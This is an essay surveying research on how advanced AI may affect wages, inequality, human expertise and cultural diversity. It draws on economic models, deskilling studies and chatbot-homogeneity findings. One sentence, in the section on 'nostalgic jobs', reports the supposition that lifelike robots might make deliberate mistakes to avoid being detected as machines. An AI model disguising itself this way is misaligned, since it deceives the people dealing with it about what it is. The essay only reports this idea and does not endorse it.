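Q is the economy's total computing power, and A is now the output from one unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the computing needed to replace one of them at the most demanding work they do. The wage for that skill is A · CEU(s). In the earlier example, the repairer's CEU is a tenth of a compute-hour for each hour worked. People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise automating the work would be profitable.

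People therefore keep positive wages, but their share of total income falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On those estimates, eight billion brains perform roughly 100,000 to 10 million times as many operations as the computers. If computing power grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in about eight to twelve years. This comparison assumes that an operation in a chip is worth as much as one in a brain, which nobody has established.

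Restrepo also proves a more hopeful result, that total wages will be at least as high as they were before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced things in the old way and earned the old wages. In a competitive economy this move can't increase total output, so they must already produce and earn at least that much outside the zone.

Korinek and Suh's wage collapse is compatible with this because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages under AGI with wages in an economy where computers do no work. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is A, the same as if machines did no work. Workers today earn more than A because they work with machines that can't produce without them. They can lose this extra pay and still earn no less than they would without machines.

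Restrepo's proof also fails if the economy depends on scarce resources besides computing power and skill, as he acknowledges. People in the AI-free zone would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. He expects the harm to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they add a fixed resource such as minerals to the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

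### If AI becomes more expensive to run

Human work would be better protected if AI became more expensive as there was more of it. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, models the growth of AI capital, K, as

yearly change in K = R&D investment + (θ − δ) · K − F − V(K),

where θ is the rate at which AI improves itself, δ is depreciation, F is fixed costs and V(K) is running costs. If running costs grow faster than K, they eventually use up all the gains and K stops growing. For example, suppose that K would otherwise grow by 10% a year, and that running costs are 0.1% of K². Leaving out investment and fixed costs, growth stops when K reaches 100. Human wages then settle at a level above zero.

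Stiefenhofer contrasts this with a case in which costs grow more slowly than K, so that AI capital grows forever and wages fall to zero. The proof that wages fall is faulty because it covers only values of the substitution parameter ρ above 1, which standard production functions exclude. For values between 0 and 1, wages rise with AI capital under the paper's own formula, although labour's share of income still falls to zero. Rising costs would therefore protect labour's share of income, but the model doesn't show that wages would fall to zero without them.

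It is unclear whether costs would rise this way. The computing needed for a given job is falling fast, but electricity, cooling and sites for data centres could become more expensive as the industry grows. If these increases raised the price of a compute-hour from $10 back to $100, the repairer's ceiling would return to $10.

### Bottlenecks and "AI as normal technology"

The models describe where an economy ends up, but getting there may take a long time. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, who call their view "AI as normal technology", compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution. But they expect AI to spread through the economy as earlier technologies did, with a long delay between a discovery and its widespread use. Factories took some forty years to get most of the benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them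 around electric motors.

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and hopes that people and AI together will achieve a "co-superintelligence". He also thinks workers could harm themselves by assuming the worst. Some people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich before their skills become worthless. If AI amplifies human ability instead, he argues, they will have missed the best time in history to build skills.

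Software offers some evidence for this view. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise in proportion either. A release also needs people to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. If writing code were 36% of the work and AI made it 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30%, assuming nothing else changed. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they would rise by only 56%.

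People whose work is a bottleneck can earn a lot while it lasts. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, say that if labour remains essential for some important goods, demand for it "will go off the charts" and its share of income could even rise. But high pay is also a reason to automate the work. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. In Restrepo's model, these are the tasks that machines end up doing.

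If Narayanan is right, then, workers have time, possibly decades. His November essay with Kapoor and Bommasani also describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. But Narayanan makes an exception for a break with past experience, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't worry much about it. Even slow change can transform work eventually, as electricity transformed factories over decades.

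### Work that people want a person to do

Some work might stay human because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo doubts that this will protect much work, because he thinks enough computing could make up for the lack of a "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that has the abilities of a whole team of world experts, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or on a human doctor if an AI could better diagnose a sick child.

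He is probably right about diagnosis, where patients mainly want the correct answer. He is less convincing about company. A better machine wouldn't satisfy someone who wants to see an old friend or watch two people play chess, because the people are part of what they want. If customers insist on a human, no amount of computing can replace one, so the ceiling on wages for that kind of work disappears and pay can grow along with customers' incomes.

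Total pay for human work would depend on how much of their income people spent on it. Workers now receive about 60% of national income. In an economy ten times as large, they would receive the same total if people spent only 6% of their income on human work and all of it went to wages. The money might be very unevenly divided, however. Spending on care would employ many more people than the same spending on recorded music, because a carer can keep only a few people company, while a popular singer can sell recordings to millions.

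Ben Thompson, who makes his living writing the technology newsletter Stratechery, is hopeful about demand for human-made content. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he admits that this might be "wishful thinking" and adds that if he is doomed, everyone else probably is too.

Societies could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers, that people may keep for themselves after machines can do it. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is possible. But Korinek and Suh give two reasons why such jobs might not last. If machines became much fairer judges than people, leaving trials to people would be hard to defend. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from humans, and they could even make deliberate mistakes to avoid detection.

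Someone who pays extra for a human musician gets what they want, so nothing is wasted. But a law that keeps people in jobs where customers would prefer a machine has a growing economic cost. Korinek and Suh calculate what would happen if a government slowed automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government would step in after about 14 years, and wages would then keep rising instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but would eventually give up almost everything that full automation could have produced.

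### Living from capital

People without wages could live on income from property. In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has always needed workers. A worker with two hammers gains little from a third, so when the rich built up more capital, each unit of it earned less and wages rose. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality, and capital's share of income in rich countries, historically between 20% and 40%, would rise towards 100%.

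Most people own little of the capital that would gain value from automation. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and about 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City would gain little value from automation, since nobody can use it to make chips or robots.

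The gap could also keep widening. Suppose one person has $100,000 and another has $10 million, and both earn 10% a year. The first spends all of the income, while the second reinvests half. After 50 years, the second person goes from 100 times as rich as the first to over 1,100 times as rich. Wealthy investors can also invest in private companies that are closed to everyone else. Such companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could reach a Gini coefficient of 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

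Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If machines replaced those workers, the capital each country started with would roughly fix how rich it was relative to the others.

Trammell and Patel's conclusion is about inequality, not poverty. In an economy that had grown a hundredfold, someone with a small index fund might live better than a millionaire does now. But people who start with nothing would still have nothing, however fast capital grew. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) complains of losing track of the separate questions in their essay, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Dos Capital* that the assumptions in such debates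 are often unstated and sometimes false.

People who start with nothing might also lose the chance to become rich through talent. Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, points out that money has never been very good at buying talent. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, and his rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and was much better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX still became far more successful. But anyone who can pay for the chips can run copies of a brilliant AI. Investors could then fund hundreds of companies without needing a human founder, and the people who were rich when this began might permanently remain the richest.

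Even company owners might not be safe, because they would depend on AI managers whose decisions they couldn't judge and who might serve them badly. Companies that reinvested everything would also outgrow those that paid their human owners enough to live on.

### Basic income and shared ownership

If most people own too little to live on, governments could redistribute the income from AI. Trammell and Patel see a global, highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. It would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their machines to a country that didn't tax them. Restrepo suggests either providing a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

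A country rich in AI could easily afford a basic income. Paying $20,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion a year, more than a fifth of the country's present output. If output grew tenfold, the same payments would cost about 2% of it. A tax at a fixed rate would let payments grow with the economy. In Stiefenhofer's model, a 30% tax on income from AI gives the public $3 for every $7 the owners keep, however large that income becomes.

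Making the payments last is the harder problem. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of it. Giving each citizen shares in AI companies might be safer, since governments usually find it harder to take property than to cut a benefit. But some people would sell their shares and end up with nothing, and a ban on sales would leave everyone dependent on whoever managed the shares for them.

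Neither remedy would make people needed again. Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI world "we would not be missed".

### What the job figures can and cannot tell

None of this is yet visible in overall employment. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.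 It also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

The layoff count could be too high or too low. An executive may blame AI for cuts that have more to do with weak sales, or say nothing about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired, including juniors who would have been learning the job.

Even perfect figures couldn't show what will happen in the long run, because optimists and pessimists expect much the same thing at this stage. Narayanan expects people to keep working while organisations slowly adapt. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first and collapse only later. The construction boom fits both accounts, since building data centres takes workers whether or not AI eventually replaces most of the workforce.

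Pay in individual occupations would be more informative than total employment. If Restrepo is right, the wage for a job that machines can fully do should follow the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. Translators' rates, for example, would keep falling whenever AI translation got cheaper, even if many translators still had work. If rates held steady while AI translation became both better and cheaper, customers would evidently be paying for something the machine didn't provide.

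## Whether expertise survives when machines do the work

If AI drives translators' rates down far enough, few people will spend years learning to translate for a living. A government may still need someone who can tell when a machine has mistranslated a treaty. Expertise can therefore be worth having even when the market no longer gives anyone a reason to acquire it.

Machines can erode expertise in three ways. Skilled people may stop practising and get worse. Beginners may let a machine do the work they would have learned from, and never acquire the skill. Experts who have kept their skills may find a machine's work too advanced to judge. These problems need different remedies, because practice can help a rusty surgeon but won't enable a mathematician to follow a 17-million-line proof.

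### Skills that fade without practice

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 but still did some examinations without it, which let Budzyń and colleagues (2025) test whether the doctors had come to depend on it. Their study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covers 1,443 unaided examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

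Margaret Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, explains why the drop in detection may not be a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods in which the patients differed. After they adjusted for the differences they had measured, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period. But they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found, and it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients went without the software. One difference strengthens the result, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

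A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI and then stopped. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations at first, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their rates before and after using the software did not differ significantly once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

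Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The software also didn't measurably help the experienced Norwegians, so they were unlikely to come to depend on it. Finally, the Norwegian trial excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor would probably miss first.

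For now, this is most of the direct evidence on decay in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study alone for the loss of unaided skill, and concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. In a call-centre study, by contrast, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from it. These studies cover months or a few years, so they can't confirm the steady decline that Sahoo's model assumes.

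### Skills that beginners never acquire

The evidence is stronger for beginners, because researchers have run randomised trials. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could produce the full correct code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

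The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% (Shen and Tamkin report 17%). The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. On average, AI didn't make people significantly faster, since some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers with AI by how they had used it.

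| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

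The groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so keener programmers may have asked more questions. Although new to Trio, more than half the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. The assistant was an old chat model, and Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, which require less thought from the user.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% better grades on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse grades on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers. They also did better in practice, and their exam grades were about the same as those of students who had practised without AI.

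AI can also help people learn. In a trial at the University of Minnesota, law students who used AI to make sense of legal materials did better at a later stage, when they worked without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The researchers had expected these students to struggle. Midwest Frontier AI, a site about AI in professional work, adds that AI helped the weakest students most and may have made the strongest students' work worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* (2026) cautions that the tasks were more structured than much real legal work, and that the effects of relying on AI for years remain unknown. People may learn when AI explains something but they still have to use it themselves, which would explain the results of all three trials.

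Most professionals learn their judgement on the job, so somebody has to hire them first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers controlled for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, reports that after firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell sharply compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. But the declines were concentrated where AI automates work rather than assisting people with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

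Trainees' work has traditionally paid for their training. A junior lawyer drafts memos that a client pays for, a senior lawyer corrects them, and after some years the junior can correct other people's memos. If AI drafts the memos, the firm saves money immediately, but ten years later it lacks enough lawyers with ten years' experience. Robotic surgery had a similar effect on training before generative AI. The expert at the console could control the whole operation, so trainees took part less, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

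Firms could instead hire juniors to review the machine's drafts, but Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, calls this a bootstrapping problem, because juniors who start as reviewers never make the mistakes that teach lawyers what to look for. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo has left out a decisive precedent because she once made that mistake and someone corrected her.

Nobody knows how much AI has reduced the development of new expertise across the economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that companies' usage data mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure whether people form new skills, but only on a small scale. A profession could therefore look healthy in the usage data for years after it had stopped producing experts.

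### What happened to Autor's hope

Until recently, some economists hoped for nearly the opposite. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the MIT economist David Autor (2024) argued that earlier computers had replaced clerks and skilled production workers while making the judgement of doctors and lawyers more valuable. He thought AI could reverse this by supporting judgement itself, so that workers with the right basic training might make decisions that only elite professionals make today. Autor called this attainable but did not predict it. He also warned that tools can be dangerous to people without training. A nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but can injure a hobbyist.

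Later research suggests that workers may gain less from this than he hoped. In *Expertise*, a study of earlier automation, Autor and Thompson (2025) found that when machines took over an occupation's expert tasks, employment rose but wages fell. More people could do the work, but the expertise that remained was less scarce.

Autor and six researchers at Google then tested AI's effect on expertise directly in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026). They followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and gave a randomly chosen group of them an AI drafting assistant. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, attorneys who didn't know which lawyers had used AI scored the drafts. AI raised the quality of the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after ten days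 and 0.38 after ninety, enough to lift an average lawyer above about 65% of colleagues without it. Junior lawyers gained the most, as Autor had hoped in 2024.

When lawyers had to review a patent draft without AI, those who had used it for the previous three months did 0.32 standard deviations better on average than those who hadn't, according to The Signal, a newsletter about AI. But the gain came from senior lawyers, who did 0.45 standard deviations better. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that juniors showed no average gain, but had more strong scores and more weak ones. Autor and colleagues think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

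The result for juniors rests on very few people. Only 91 lawyers completed the full trial, and the unaided review included only 24 juniors, seven of them in the group without AI, according to a Korean summary on the developers' forum PyTorchKR (2026). Google also paid for the trial and supplied the tool. Still, the seniors' improvement is evidence that AI use doesn't always erode skill, and the juniors' results fit what Shen and Tamkin saw among programmers. AI can help more people produce expert work without making them experts. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor advises young professionals to "beware of the illusion of competence".

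### Judging work above one's own level

Even experts who keep their skills may struggle to check the work of a machine that is better than they are. This matters less if checking an answer is easier than finding it.

People can check some mathematical results without having the skill to discover them, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move each point in space according to formulas made of sums and powers. It says that if the Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Confirming it only requires calculating the determinant and showing that two different points land in the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian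 conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Jarrahi (2026) argues in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?* that AI has made knowledge easier to produce but not easier to verify. This is still true of most professional work but no longer true of mathematics, where programs could check even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people can hardly read.

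Software is somewhere in between, because tests catch some errors and human reviewers look for the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem. If a team spends the same hours on review and receives twice as many changes, each change gets half the review time, and code that works but that nobody understands can accumulate without being reverted.

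Developers are also taking on work they can't easily check. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI had made possible, and about 37% described work they couldn't have done before. Choudhuri argues that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers must keep judging that work themselves. People new to a field are poorly placed to do this.

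Doctors have no quick way to check an AI's diagnosis. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 about written cases scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't. The model alone scored 92%. Access to it barely improved the doctors' scores, probably because they couldn't tell when to defer to it. In other experiments, doctors followed incorrect AI advice even after training in how such systems fail.

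These two kinds of mistake decide whether human review is worth having. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches a share s of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share f of its correct answers. Review improves the results only if

e · s > (1 − e) · f.

As a machine improves, human review can start to do more harm than good, even if the reviewer loses no skill. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a machine's errors and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, review removes 50 errors per 1,000 cases and adds 45, so it helps slightly. If a better machine is wrong 1% of the time, the same reviewer removes 5 errors and adds about 50. To be useful again, the reviewer would have to overrule fewer than about 1 in 200 correct answers.

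Reviewers could do better by looking only at cases where the machine's confidence is low or where two different machines give different answers. They would then need to understand the machines' typical failures more than the average case. This is still expertise, but it is harder to learn for someone who has never handled the average case.

### What chess and Go show

Games provide the best evidence that expertise can thrive after machines overtake people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, in 2016. Millions of people still play both games, professionals earn a living from them, and tournaments draw audiences.

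Human play also improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, but rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. A player could score higher on this measure by memorising a machine's openings without understanding much more, but tournament players can't consult a computer, so they were at least relying on their own knowledge.

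Training with computers also helped chess players. Song Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, cites a study in which it raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. The gains went mostly to weaker players, and those at world-champion level did not improve. Not every player is content to be weaker than a machine. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that AI could not be defeated even if he became the best human player.

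Human chess survived largely because spectators want to watch people, whereas patients mostly want a correct diagnosis. Law is more of a contest than medicine, and people do watch trials, but clients hire lawyers to win, so a client whose opponent uses a better AI lawyer will want one too.

Chess players also need unaided skill because tournaments ban computers. But nothing stops people from using AI on Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. Song Yao followed 10,419 of its users. He could not observe AI use directly, so he looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and doing rapid debugging less often. After ChatGPT's release, users whose practice showed more of these signs gained fewer rating points, about 18 fewer for each standard deviation, or 6% of the average gain.

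But this difference was smaller and not statistically significant among users who had reached international contests that prohibit AI. For newer programmers at one of these contests, a shift towards AI-style practice was even associated with higher team scores. Song Yao attributes this to selection, because only people who had used AI to learn would get through the qualifying rounds. The contests can therefore identify people with real skill, but the data don't show that a ban makes anyone learn more.

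Medicine and law could copy such contests by requiring an unaided exam for a licence, but the feedback would be harder to copy. A chess program can rate a move within seconds. A doctor who removes a polyp soon learns from the laboratory what it was, but one who overlooks a polyp may find out only years later, when the patient has cancer, or never. A patent lawyer may not learn that a claim is badly worded until someone challenges it years later. Training on old cases with known outcomes would narrow this gap, and AI could supply them cheaply.

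Games also need only a few experts. Fifty excellent players are enough for a country to have a thriving Go elite, but a country with only that many excellent doctors would face a health crisis if the machines failed.

### Unaided practice

Airlines have dealt with automation for decades, and regulators require pilots to pass regular simulator tests. In 2013 the American aviation regulator also urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions. But practice needs to cover the right skills. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that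 an instrument had failed.

Hospitals could require doctors to do some of their work without AI, but some patients would then get worse care. Margaret Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with detection software and 36.7% without it. If a hospital did every fifth colonoscopy unaided and got similar results, it would miss adenomas that the software would have helped find in about 16 of every 1,000 patients. The Norwegian results suggest that regular unaided work might be unnecessary if lost skill returns quickly. Training on simulators would avoid the harm to patients but take up doctors' time.

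Airlines pay for their pilots' simulator sessions and pass the cost on to passengers. They still need the pilots, and since every airline has to provide the sessions, none can undercut the others by skipping them. A hospital that no longer needs people to read its scans would have no reason to pay for training them. The government would have to fund a reserve of people who could take over in an emergency, much as it funds military reservists. The reserve might seem wasteful in years without an emergency, which would make it an easy target for cuts.

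### Tutors that withhold answers

A tutor that gives hints is cheap to run because it can use the same model as one that gives answers, and Bastani and colleagues' trial suggests that it avoids most of the harm. The learner has to work harder, but this may add little time. In the table of programmers, those who asked only about concepts finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 19.5 minutes for those who had AI write everything.

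People will be tempted to avoid even that effort. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. A company that sells only the stricter tutor also risks losing students to a chatbot that will do their homework. Schools and employers can overcome this by choosing the tool for their students or staff, but employers will do that only while they expect to need the skill.

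Firms have never been keen to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the trainee afterwards. When the skill loses its market value, neither rivals nor the firm itself will want the trainee, so the firm has even less reason to pay. Learners would then have to pay for their own training, as amateur musicians do, or persuade the public to fund it.

### Restrictions in schools

The two largest school districts in the United States announced restrictions on student use of AI in September 2026. New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

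The case for such rules is strongest for young children, who don't yet have the basic skills to question an AI's answer. But a complete ban also excludes useful help. Song Yao cites two large randomised trials in Chinese classrooms, in which students did worse when they used smartphones freely and better when teachers guided their use. A school ban also has little effect at home, where students do much of their practice.

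An MIT committee has suggested allowing unrestricted AI use on assignments in MIT courses if the main assessment prohibits it. Students would then have a reason to learn from the AI they use. Instructors would not have to police homework, but a student who relies on AI all term may realize they haven't learned the material only when it is too late to catch up.

Taxpayers already fund schools, so both measures would cost them little more. Motivating students would be harder. They care about unaided exams because good grades lead to a university place or a job. If grades stopped leading to either, schools would have to rely on curiosity, pride and parental pressure, which are enough for only some children.

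### Post-instrumental learning

The educational remedies so far assume that students will need to do the work themselves one day. Kai Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, drops this assumption and imagines an AI that carries out any specified task perfectly. Yao argues that people would still need "post-instrumental learning", which maintains five capacities:

- setting and revising the goals that a machine pursues;
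- giving reasons for relying on its output;
- contesting its decisions;
- refusing to use it, and rebuilding a practice without it;
- taking part in the shared activities through which people learn to judge.

Yao calls the loss of these capacities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary deskilling. It occurs, for example, when a public agency issues correct decisions that nobody there can explain. In practice, teachers would stop treating an essay as proof of understanding and would ask the student to defend it.

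Yao answers several likely objections. The argument starts from a perfect machine so that the case for learning won't weaken as AI improves. Some may object that people already depend on specialists they don't understand. Yao agrees that nobody can master everything, but replies that a small group of experts isn't enough if the people affected by a decision can't reach anyone who will explain or correct it. Others may object that human judgement is often biased or tired, but Yao says the proposal isn't meant to defend human involvement for its own sake. Yao also argues that teaching people to use AI wouldn't be enough, because a skilled user still needs an institution that listens to complaints.

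These are good replies, but the argument stipulates that Yao's perfect AI has no rightful authority to decide which goals should govern, so people have to choose them by definition. Someone who favours a handover would deny that stipulation. The five capacities may also depend on the skills they are supposed to outlive. If Cline is right that lawyers learn to criticise memos by writing bad ones, a student who has never written an essay unaided may not be able to defend one. Schools would then have to keep many of the old exercises, though for a different purpose.

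Preserving expertise would mainly take people's time. Teachers would spend longer on oral exams, and agencies would need staff who understand decisions well enough to explain and reverse them. No employer has a reason to pay for teaching citizens to challenge benefits decisions, since the gain goes to those citizens and to others whom the agency treats better afterwards. Taxpayers would have to fund this teaching, as they fund public libraries and legal aid, and they would need to see its value before they lost the ability to contest the machines' decisions.

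## Whether a diversity of values, cultures and powers survives

To contest a machine's decision, people need to imagine a different one. That becomes harder if everyone gets their ideas from the same few AI models. These models could narrow the range of what people think without anyone intending it, and they give the companies that run them influence over what everyone reads.

### Why AI answers resemble one another

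Developers usually train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose 40% of readers would most like a poem about the sea, 35% one about a train and 25% one about a grandmother. If readers approve only of their favourite, a chatbot trained for average approval does best by writing about the sea every time, even though 60% of readers wanted something else. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for straying too far from the original model, which preserves some variety. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise.

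If a popular chatbot always writes about the sea, it affects millions of people, while a human ghostwriter with the same habit would affect a few dozen clients. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered each request 50 times, on settings that encourage variety. Software then represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and scored the similarity of pairs of answers from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

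When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both came from the Qwen family, so they may have had similar training. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river.

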